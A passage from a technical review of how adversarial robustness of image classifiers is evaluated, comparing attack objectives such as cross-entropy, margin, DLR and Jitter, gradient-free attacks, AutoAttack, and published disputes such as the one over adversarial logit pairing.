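| Inside the network or in preprocessing | Fails | Fails | Often works |
| Through randomness | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Every row has exceptions. Rescaling the logits can fix softmax saturation in a cross-entropy attack. Saturation can still affect a margin attack on an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities.

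When the gradient fails inside the network, BPDA can repair PGD on either objective, and SPSA can fail if its probes are too small. PGD may also still partly work without repair. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. PGD reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 32.38% with the cross-entropy and 32.09% with the margin, so the objective hardly mattered. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images with more queries and ten restarts.

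Averaging can make all three attacks work against randomness, but SPSA needs more of it. If the defence makes new random choices for every query, the noise can swamp the small difference between SPSA's two probes, as with random logit scaling. Gradient-free attacks can therefore be much weaker against such defences. On a randomised ensemble with 82.39% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and reduced accuracy to 48.81% with the cross-entropy and 49.37% with DLR, their rescaled version of the margin. The gradient-free Square Attack, averaging 20 queries per candidate, reduced it only to 78.61%.

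Cross-entropy gave stronger attacks than DLR in all nine of their tests on randomised defences, although six of those tests used variants of one model. They point out that raising the cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the true class. A confident error is more likely to persist on the next random draw than one close to the decision boundary.

### Logit scale and the DLR loss

The scale of the logits doesn't affect PGD with sign steps on the margin, but it affects how large the constant c must be in the full Carlini–Wagner attack. In the toy classifier at s = 0.001, c must be at least 400, so a search that stops at c = 100 finds no adversarial example, even though the nearest one is still 0.447 away.

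Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove the dependence on scale. While the classifier is right, it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_a) / (z_y − z_b)

where z_a is the largest logit among the wrong classes and z_b the second largest. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, so the loss is unaffected by shifts as well as by scale. In the toy classifier the loss at the starting point is −0.5 for every s. It lies between −1 and 0 while the label is right and becomes positive when the label is wrong.

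The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. If r is the ratio (z_y − z_a) / (z_y − z_b), the gradient is

∇DLR = [∇z_a − (1 − r)∇z_y − r∇z_b] / (z_y − z_b)

Like a margin attack, the attack raises the strongest rival's logit, but it puts less weight on lowering the true class's logit and also pushes down the second rival's. When the two rivals are nearly tied, r is close to 1 and the true class has almost no weight in the gradient.

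This can help or hurt. In the toy classifier, r is 0.5 and the gradient is (0, 0.75), so a single sign step changes only x2 and needs a budget of 0.5 instead of 1/3. Taking several steps fixes this, because the attack starts to lower x1 as soon as x2 has moved.

### One rival at a time

An untargeted margin attack follows whichever wrong class has the largest logit, even if another class would be easier to reach. Take a classifier with a single input x, a starting point of 0, a budget of 1 and three logits:

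- z1 = 0 (the true class)
- z2 = −1 + 0.1x
- z3 = −2 − 4x

Class 2 is the strongest rival, so the margin attack raises x to 1, where class 2 still trails by 0.9. Class 3 would have won at any x below −0.5. The DLR attack also raises x, with an extra push away from class 3. The cross-entropy loss gives class 3 some weight, and class 3's logit has a steep enough slope that the attack lowers x. If all the logits were ten times larger, class 3 would have almost no weight and the cross-entropy attack would fail too.

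The usual remedy is to target each wrong class in turn, as BETA does. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the attack success rates of this approach and the two standard objectives, using 20-step PGD.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 41.89% | 78.78% |
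| Margin to the strongest rival | 49.13% | 74.55% | 45.08% | 81.19% |
| Margin to each class in turn | 51.36% | 76.52% | 47.56% | 82.97% |

Trying each class gained about two points over the ordinary margin, but it takes one run per class. Gao and colleagues instead attack only the few wrong classes with the largest logits and stop as soon as one attack succeeds. This cut the running time by 76% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100.

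Croce and Hein's targeted version of DLR for a class t is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

where z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. With the original denominator, a target in third place would make the fraction exactly 1, and the attack would have no slope to follow.

In a comparison of nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starts, the targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST the untargeted version was stronger on six of nine networks, so using the runs for different targets isn't always better.

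### Two halves of unequal size

Even with a single rival class, an attack can change the margin by raising the rival's logit or lowering the true class's, and the two gradients may point in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attack can fail when one gradient is much larger than the other. In its one-dimensional example, the true class's logit falls steeply to the right of the input, so the attack moves right and reaches the edge of its budget without changing the label. Moving left, where the rival's logit rises, would have produced an error, but the gradient at the input reflects only how the margin changes nearby.

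The imbalance can be measured by taking the pixels where the two gradients conflict and splitting them by which gradient is larger. The absolute slopes of the margin are then summed within each group, and the larger sum is divided by the smaller. The ratio is a warning sign, but it does not measure robustness. One defence had a higher ratio than another yet was 34 percentage points more accurate under attack.

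Their margin decomposition (MD) attack uses only one half of the margin for its first 20 steps, then the full margin for the next 80. Successive restarts alternate between the halves. Ma's group ran it on 17 CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 8/255. On six of them, it brought accuracy more than two points below the lowest reached by four other untargeted attacks. The table gives the accuracy of those six, with AutoAttack for comparison.

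| Training method | PGD | Margin | DLR | MD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| MMA | 47.96% | 48.10% | 46.39% | 43.82% | 41.51% |
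| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 20.57% | 17.32% | 16.55% |

On the first four networks, switching from the cross-entropy loss to the margin loss did not improve the attack. Both attacks missed adversarial examples that would have lowered the measured accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The softmax can't explain this, since the margin attack doesn't use it.

However, the margin attack in these tests may have been weaker than it should have been. It left a network with standard adversarial training at 51.49% accuracy, while PGD on the cross-entropy left it at 45.32%. Croce and Hein found a gap of only about one point on the similar network of Mądry and colleagues. The 50.15% figure for JARN-AT1 therefore looks doubtful.

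Part of MD's advantage also comes from its step size, which starts at 2ε, while the PGD baseline used ε/10. Croce and Hein varied the step size on the same adversarial interpolation network. Raising it from ε/10 to 2ε lowered accuracy under the cross-entropy loss from 71.69% to 62.52%. This drop is about a third of the 28-point gap between PGD and MD in the table.

A separate experiment gives better evidence for the imbalance itself. With 20-step PGD, raising only the rival class's logit was a stronger attack than using the full margin on the first four networks in the table, but a weaker one on the network with standard adversarial training. On the adversarial interpolation network, Ma's group found a case where the attack could succeed by raising the true class's logit.

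Label smoothing seems to be one cause. It trains the network to give the true class less than full probability and to share the rest equally among the other classes, which flattens the gradients of their logits. Ma and colleagues added it to two networks:

| Training | PGD: without, with smoothing | MD: without, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00%, 10.86% | 0.00%, 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32%, 51.15% | 44.70%, 44.54% |

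Smoothing made both networks look more robust under PGD and made no real difference under MD.

SPSA doesn't help, because it estimates the gradient of the same unbalanced objective. With 8,192 directions and 100 steps, it fooled the adversarial interpolation network on 24.8% of images, compared with 27.5% for PGD. When Ma's group ran SPSA with the two-stage objective from MD, its success rate rose to 40.3%. The same change raised the success rate by 17.4 points on the feature scattering network and 10.9 points on the sensible training network.

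Trying every target class removes most of the problem caused by imbalanced gradients. On the adversarial interpolation network, targeted DLR left 37.53% accuracy and a targeted version of MD left 37.54%. The largest advantage for targeted MD on any of the 17 networks was 1.52 points. Imbalanced gradients are therefore mainly a problem for evaluations that rely on one untargeted attack.

### Croce and Hein's comparison of losses

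Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison on 43 networks also included DLR. The table gives average robust accuracy under APGD and under the version of standard PGD that did best most often.

| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

A few networks account for most of these differences. Under APGD, three networks account for about three quarters of the margin loss's advantage over cross-entropy. One is Atzmon's network, whose softmax is saturated. Another is the Max-Mahalanobis network without adversarial training, which kept 85.58% accuracy under cross-entropy and almost none under the margin loss. The third is an MNIST network whose accuracy was 23.83% under cross-entropy and zero under the margin loss. On the other 40 networks, the margin loss's average advantage was only about 1.2 points.

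DLR's advantage over the margin is even more concentrated. It comes from two networks with bilateral adversarial training and one with adversarial interpolation, all trained with label smoothing. Without those three, the margin would have been stronger by about 0.4 points. The gap was largest on one of the bilateral networks, where the best margin attack left 56.71% accuracy and the best DLR attack left 35.15%. The margin never beat DLR by more than five points on any network.

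The gradient formula suggests that DLR beats the margin on these networks because its gradient loses most of the true class's term, which was misleading. Label smoothing brings the wrong classes' logits close together, which pushes r towards 1 and removes most of that term. Scale invariance, which Croce and Hein give as the reason for using DLR, can't explain its lead, because PGD takes the same sign steps on the margin at any scale.

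### Jitter and later losses

Logits can also be too small. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks and found two that gave all classes fairly similar softmax probabilities. One of these, by Jin and Rinard, never gave any class a probability above 0.51. Schwinn and colleagues also noticed that untargeted attacks tend to produce the same few mistakes, such as labelling cats as dogs.

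Their Jitter loss addresses both problems. It first rescales the logits by the largest absolute logit, ‖z‖∞:

ẑ = softmax(α · z / ‖z‖∞)

It then measures how far the result is from the correct answer, with random noise added to make the attack explore different classes:

L = ‖ẑ + noise − Y‖₂

Here Y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and the attacker chooses α and the amount of noise. Once the attack succeeds, Jitter divides this distance by the size of the perturbation, which favours smaller perturbations.

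Jitter was the strongest of four losses on all 19 networks when APGD was used for the search. The table gives the accuracy remaining after the attacks. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each network.

| Networks | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard's | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Average of the other 18 | 54.8% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.5% |

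On the other 18 networks, Jitter's lead over the next best loss was at most 2.3 points. DLR beat the margin loss on average across all 19 networks, but only because of Jin and Rinard's network. The margin loss was stronger than DLR on 16 of them.

Rescaling alone reduced accuracy on Jin and Rinard's network from 52.34% to 18.29% under the cross-entropy, and the noise reduced it from 18.13% to 7.54%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the original attack's failure to the small logits. That may be right for the cross-entropy, which spreads its weight over all the other classes when the logits are nearly equal, but it doesn't explain why the margin attack left accuracy at 47.78%, since shrinking the logits doesn't change the signs of the margin loss's gradient.

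Unlike DLR, Jitter can be weakened by adding a constant to every logit. Adding 1,000 to each one doesn't change the probabilities, but it makes ‖z‖∞ very large, which brings the rescaled logits closer together. A network with a large constant in all its logits could therefore weaken the attack without being any more robust.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses a loss based on the margin between probabilities rather than logits. In its tests, an attack using this loss outperformed all the other individual attacks, including those on the cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR. This is surprising because Carlini and Wagner's objective based on the gap between two probabilities had often failed. The gradient of that objective vanishes when the model is very confident, but adversarially trained networks usually aren't. Most of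 the networks that Schwinn's group examined had an average confidence of about 67%.

Gao and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2022, when they compared seven ways of rescaling logits and got the best results by leaving them unscaled. The 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues, in which T-MIFPE was usually the strongest loss, doesn't settle the question because it includes neither Jitter nor the probability margin.

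## What an evaluator can conclude from attacks that disagree

No loss is strongest on every network, so an evaluator who runs several attacks usually gets several accuracies for the same model. A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, and anyone can check this by measuring the perturbation and running the model on the perturbed image. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the image has no adversarial example, because the attack may have failed to find one that exists.

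A model's true robust accuracy is its accuracy against the best possible attack, so its accuracy against any given attack is an upper bound. If one attack leaves 80% accuracy and another leaves 40%, the true robust accuracy is at most 40%, and averaging the two figures would make no sense.

The evaluator can often lower the bound further by combining the attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a model labels 85% of clean images correctly and two attacks reduce its accuracy to 50% and 49%. The combined accuracy is close to 49% if the attacks fool nearly the same images, but could be as low as 50 + 49 − 85 = 14% if they fool different ones. The evaluator can't tell which is the case from the separate accuracies, so they have to keep the result for each image.

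Showing that R is above some value takes a mathematical proof, which an attack can't provide. Researchers have proved such lower bounds for some networks. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Their combined attacks left an accuracy of 93.96%, so R lies between those two figures. Their attack on the cross-entropy alone left 95.32%. Most networks have no useful proven lower bound, so R could be anywhere between zero and the lowest accuracy that an attack has left.

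### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average loss when each input is replaced by its worst allowed version. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is 1 − R. An evaluator can only measure the risk under a particular attack f. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity to f = true risk − risk measured with f = (accuracy under f) − R

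Nobody can calculate this exactly without knowing R, but any stronger attack gives a minimum value for it. In the 2018 tests, that minimum ranged from barely above zero for the adversarially trained network to 75 percentage points for the High-level Guided Denoiser.

A model can be obscure and still partly robust. Atzmon's CIFAR-10 network has an obscurity of at least 39 points to PGD on the cross-entropy, yet it keeps about 40% of its accuracy under every attack researchers have tried. JPEG compression has a lower minimum obscurity, 15 points, but no robustness at the budget tested.

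Uesato et al. call a model transparent if some efficient attack comes close to its true adversarial risk. They argue that designers should aim for transparency, because without it a high score could reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Adversarial training also needs an efficient attack, since it has to find new adversarial examples throughout training. They advise asking, before running an attack, whether it would find adversarial examples if the model had them. PGD clearly would not if the model uses a long purification process that makes gradients vanish.

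### Changing one part at a time

Obscurity measures how badly an attack did but doesn't identify the cause. To find it, the evaluator has to change one part of the attack and keep the others fixed. The table gives invented results for four defences, each tested on the same 1,000 images with the same budget.

| Invented defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | SPSA, margin | All three combined |
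|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% | 42% | 46% | 41% |
| B | 90% | 76% | 75% | 24% | 22% |
| C | 85% | 50% | 49% | 52% | 46% |
| D | 90% | 71% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

On defence A, changing only the objective lowers accuracy by 36 points, so the problem is the cross-entropy loss. A saturated softmax is the likely reason for a gap that large, and running the cross-entropy attack in float64 could help confirm it. SPSA does slightly worse than PGD on the margin loss, which is normal for an attack that estimates its gradient from noisy samples.

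On defence B, changing the objective makes little difference, but SPSA does far better than PGD on the same margin. SPSA uses less information about the model, so it should not beat PGD by 51 points unless the backpropagated gradient is misleading or missing. A strict comparison would also use the same update rule, number of steps and starting points for both attacks. Uesato and colleagues use Adam for both.

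An evaluator who ran only PGD on the cross-entropy and SPSA on the margin would see a large gap on both A and B (32 and 52 points, respectively). Because the two attacks differ in both their objective and how they choose a direction, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a gap came from a saturated softmax or a broken gradient inside the network. Backpropagating the margin is enough for A, but B needs BPDA or a gradient-free attack.

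The opposite result, with SPSA weaker than PGD, says little about the gradient unless the same SPSA settings can break a comparable undefended network.

On defence C the three attacks agree to within three points, and combining them lowers the accuracy by another three points because each fools a few images that the others miss. Defence D shows a similar pattern and seems considerably more robust, but all three attacks could share a fault. If each ran once from a single starting point, D's accuracy might fall to 5% with a thousand restarts, and the results in the table would not have revealed this.

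### An unlimited budget, more steps and more restarts

One check that takes little compute is to let the attacker change every pixel by the full pixel range. The attacker can then replace the image with any other, including one that the model puts in a different class. R is therefore zero for any model that uses more than one label, and any accuracy that remains means the attack has failed. One of the ballot readers kept 64.4% accuracy in this test. Accuracy also shouldn't rise as the budget grows, but it did on that network.

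Passing this check doesn't show that the attack is strong at the budget that matters. FGSM left Inception v3 with almost no accuracy at a very large budget but was weaker than BIM at small ones.

An evaluator can check whether an attack has had enough steps by running it for longer. If accuracy is still falling when the steps run out, the measured accuracy is too high. A level curve is less informative, because an attack with a poor step size may stay stuck even after a hundred extra steps. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes. The loss usually levelled off early, below the value that their self-adjusting version reached.

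Restarts help when success depends on where the attack begins. Suppose an attack on an image succeeds from one starting point in a thousand. It misses the adversarial example 99.9% of the time with one start and 90% of the time with a hundred. With 10,000 starts, it misses in about one run in 22,000. Most evaluations use far fewer restarts, and the number can matter considerably, as happened with one published defence.

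### The dispute over logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence that adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Here z(x) is the logits of a clean image, z(x′) is the logits of its adversarial version, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training teaches the network to put both images in the same class. The penalty adds the information that they are two versions of the same image, which was meant to improve the network's internal representations.

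The paper includes two variants that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to random pairs of clean images, usually from different classes. Kannan's group included it as a baseline and were surprised that it seemed to work. They suspected that it was only making the logits smaller, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing.

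On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, adversarial logit pairing had 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks. The researchers who proposed it got 3.9% with their own version of adversarial training, and the best earlier method had 1.5%. The 27.9% was the lowest accuracy under any of eight attacks, but all eight were targeted variants of FGSM, BIM and PGD with at most ten steps. Ten steps of the largest size tried, 2/255, could move a pixel a total of only 1.25 times the budget.

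*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the defence's released ImageNet model. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released code from 20 to 100 significantly lowered the model's accuracy. A targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps made the model predict the chosen class on 98.6% of images and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced it to 0.1%.

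In plots of the loss around individual images, the surface was sometimes bumpier than on an ordinarily trained network, and lower close to the image. The attack needed more steps to cross it, but with perturbations of up to 16/255, both networks ended at roughly 0% accuracy.

Kannan's group accepted the result for the released model but said the figures in their paper came from other models, which they hadn't released, so the original 27.9% has no direct test. Their paper describes an Inception v3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network, so the models did differ. Ten steps were still too few to support the claim, because a related model kept much of its apparent robustness at 20 steps and lost nearly all of it with more.

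Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then trained their own versions of the less compute-intensive variants, because nobody had released those either. On MNIST they kept Kannan's budget of 0.3 and changed only the search, first tuning PGD's step size and number of steps and then adding restarts. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images. Step sizes are on the 0–255 scale, where the budget is 76.5.

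| Training | PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | SPSA, 200 steps | PGD, 200 steps of 50 | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The model's gradients were usable, but the usual PGD attack's search was inadequate. SPSA beat that attack by more than 16 points on both of the variants that take less compute, and an evaluator who saw only this result would have blamed the gradients. However, SPSA also had five times as many steps. With 200 larger steps, PGD did better than SPSA while still using ordinary gradients.

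Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima in the loss around each image, which hinder both SPSA and PGD. For one of the MNIST networks, they plotted the final loss from 10,000 starting points on individual images. On some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above log 10, which guarantees an error when there are ten classes.

SPSA didn't produce a similar drop, but it was run from only one start. If the reported batch size of 8,192 is the number of directions, 10,000 restarts of 200 steps would take about 33 billion queries per image. PGD needs two million gradient calculations for the same number of steps, which is feasible on a small MNIST network.

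Softmax saturation doesn't explain why PGD missed most of the adversarial examples, because logit squeezing keeps the logits small, whereas defensive distillation makes them large. An attack on the margin would probably have run into many of the same local maxima, though the paper doesn't test one.

The results for full adversarial logit pairing are less clear. On MNIST, it beat adversarial training by 1.4 points under the default attack but trailed it by 2.3 points after 10,000 restarts. Pairing looked better when clean images were mixed into the training, with 89.9% against 88.2%. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone is about one point for each figure, so neither result is strong evidence.

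On CIFAR-10, at twice the usual perturbation budget, accuracy under attack fell from 27.0% to 1.7% for logit squeezing and to zero for clean logit pairing. On Tiny ImageNet, the released logit-pairing model fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach's group conclude that the variants that need less computation give no real robustness, and that adversarial logit pairing may add a little to adversarial training, but far less than its inventors claimed.

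### What SPSA took from logit regularisation

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, asked how much of logit pairing has to do with pairing at all. If a is the vector of clean logits and b the vector of attacked ones, the penalty expands to

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²

Only the middle term brings the two sets of logits together. The other two make all the logits smaller. The variance of the logits on clean images was 8.31 with adversarial training and 4.02 with pairing. Adding a plain penalty on logit size to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing did.

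Their own defence, logit regularisation methods (LRM), combines adversarial training with label smoothing, blended training images and a version of the penalty that controls pairing and shrinkage separately. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
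| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| LRM | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Extra PGD steps were enough to reveal the weakness of label smoothing. For the other three networks, a fiftyfold increase in steps made no difference, yet SPSA still found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. A flat curve therefore does not guarantee that PGD has found all the adversarial examples. With SPSA, LRM's advantage over adversarial training shrank from 5.9 points to 2.5, and logit pairing's shrank from 3.1 to 0.7.

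Summers and Dinneen infer that both methods probably mask gradients in a way that PGD doesn't reveal even with 1,000 steps, and that some real robustness remains. The masking is plausible, but the two attacks differ in their objective as well as in how they find a direction. Summers and Dinneen used the SPSA settings of Uesato and colleagues, whose attack lowers the margin, while standard PGD raises the cross-entropy. Label smoothing, which is part of LRM, can change how well each objective works. Running PGD on the margin would have shown how much of the drop came from the objective, but they don't report that test.

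PGD also ran on the whole test set, while SPSA ran on a sample of 1,000 images because a full run would have taken roughly 90 hours, or about half a minute per image. At these accuracies, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The remaining difference of 0.7 points for logit pairing is well within that error, and the remaining 2.5 points for LRM aren't clearly outside it. Running PGD on the same 1,000 images would have taken little compute and removed one source of doubt.

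### A 2026 defence that resists only the cross-entropy

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger disagreement. Its method, ConjMask, fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network. Whenever the network gets a training image wrong or has a confidence below 0.2, ConjMask scales the image and its cross-entropy gradient to unit length and multiplies them pixel by pixel. It then replaces the pixels that have the largest products with random noise and trains on the result. ConjMask uses no adversarial training, and the finished network receives unmodified images.

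The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. APGD is Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version of PGD. LogitReg adds a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term meant to keep the outputs consistent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
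| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |

The two APGD columns differ only in the objective, so the 76-point gap for ConjMask comes from the cross-entropy loss. An EfficientNet showed the same pattern, with 68.28% and 0.20% under the two objectives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe it as robustness that depends on the objective. They present ConjMask as a test of their theory and don't claim that it is a general defence or that they ran a full AutoAttack evaluation.

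Still, the network's resistance to cross-entropy attacks reflects the weakness of those attacks more than the robustness of the network. At least 98.72% of the test images have adversarial examples, and an attacker can choose a loss that finds them. By this measure, ConjMask alone makes the network almost no more robust than ordinary training does.

The version with LogitReg has a different problem. Its accuracy is 62.71% under PGD but 36.92% under APGD with the same objective, so PGD's fixed-step search missed many adversarial examples. Zhang's group compares its 43.29% under DLR with 42.27% for TRADES. But its lowest accuracy, the 36.92% under APGD, is about five points below the lowest for TRADES, and it could fall further if an image counted as robust only when it withstood every attack.

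Softmax saturation may have stopped the cross-entropy attack on ConjMask. Penalising the variance of the logits should reduce saturation, and accuracy under that attack fell by 40 points when the penalty was added. However, the paper doesn't give the size of the logits, and the fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy gradient directly, so it could have distorted that gradient in some other way. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack would be an easy first test.

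### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein chose attacks that fail in different circumstances, so that one can succeed where another fails.

Two of the four attacks use APGD. It starts with a step size of 2ε, to cross the permitted region quickly, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best value hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size, the setting that made the default attack on logit pairing misleading.

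One APGD attack raises the cross-entropy. It was never the strongest of the four attacks on the 46 networks in Croce and Hein's main table, but it was the strongest on randomised defences. Most papers also already report a cross-entropy attack. The other APGD attack uses the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes in turn, which avoids saturation and avoids following only the highest-scoring wrong class.

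The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as Carlini–Wagner does. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, moves towards it and repeats. It uses gradients of the logits and also tries nine targets. Square Attack, which is run with 5,000 queries, is included because it doesn't use gradients.

The accuracies below show how unequal the four can be. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

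| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, Max-Mahalanobis | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, keeps only the largest activations | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| CIFAR-10, by Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
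| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| MNIST, by Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

FAB caused no additional misclassifications on the network that keeps only its largest activations, whose output jumps as the input changes. Square Attack was the strongest attack there and on MNIST, but by far the weakest on Chan's network. Against bilateral adversarial training, the four attacks together lowered accuracy 2.17 points further than the strongest one alone.

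For 48 of 49 networks without a random component, AutoAttack produced a lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was over 10 points for 13 networks and over 30 for eight. For the remaining network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than reported, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

### A standard test or a tailored attack

Croce and Hein argue for a standard test because defenders often evaluate their own work badly. Even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines reported inflated robustness figures. Croce and Hein blame the need to tune an attack separately for each defence, and want a procedure that gives the same reliable result whoever runs it. Readers could then compare defences without an independent test of each. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

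Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without needing new techniques. Most of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but the defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what they would need to change for their own. The group concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

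Their own procedure starts with reading a defence's paper and code and guessing why it might fail. They then write an objective that gradient descent can handle, try it, and revise the guess based on the result. They keep the attack as simple as possible, partly because it's easier to find out why a simple attack failed. If a defence has several components, they target the one or two that matter. Against defences that detect adversarial examples, it often helps to make the attacked image's values at an inner layer of the network match those of a natural image from another class.

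They also insist that the objective be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes a stronger attack. Many of the evaluations they examined used a loss that an attack could maximize without causing an error. AutoAttack's cross-entropy component has this weakness when there are more than two classes, which is one reason not to rely on that component alone.

Croce and Hein also tested some of the thirteen defences, with mixed results for untailored attacks. AutoAttack, without any tailoring, reduced the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy from a reported 31.4% to zero. It reduced the accuracy of the network that keeps only its largest activations from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. The latter figure was low enough to refute the claim but too high as an estimate of R, since the longer run of Square Attack left only 8.0% on a smaller sample.

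A low AutoAttack score is enough to reject a claim of robustness, but even when the score is high, an attack designed for that defence might do better. This matters most when the defence contains something the four attacks weren't built for, such as a detector that rejects suspicious images or a long purification step. Researchers may also tune their defences to a fixed test. Uesato's group warned in 2018 that a defence may improve its score against the usual attacks without reducing its true adversarial risk, and a leaderboard based on one set of attacks encourages this.

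The strength of a tailored attack depends on the skill and patience of whoever builds it. If one defence keeps 50% accuracy after an expert's week of work and another keeps 55% after an afternoon's work, an evaluator can't conclude that the second is more robust. A standard test applies the same procedure to every defence, so RobustBench can use AutoAttack to compare hundreds of models trained in similar ways.

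Practice in 2025 and 2026 is uneven. Yu and colleagues compared their new losses with AutoAttack results from RobustBench, and the ballot study ran APGD on two objectives because the cross-entropy loss might be unreliable. The random logit scaling paper included one adaptive test but not the obvious attack on ratios of logits. Zhang's group ran two of AutoAttack's components separately and didn't report the combined result, although the runs had produced the per-image results needed to calculate it.

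Software already automates part of building an attack. APGD chooses its step sizes automatically, MIFPE does the same for its logit scale, and Sheatsley and colleagues assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable components. These methods select or adjust parts that someone has already written, but they don't read a defence's code to find which component hides the adversarial examples. Tramèr's group said in 2020 that no procedure could replace that step. They were writing about fixed procedures, so their judgement doesn't settle whether software that can read and write code could do it.
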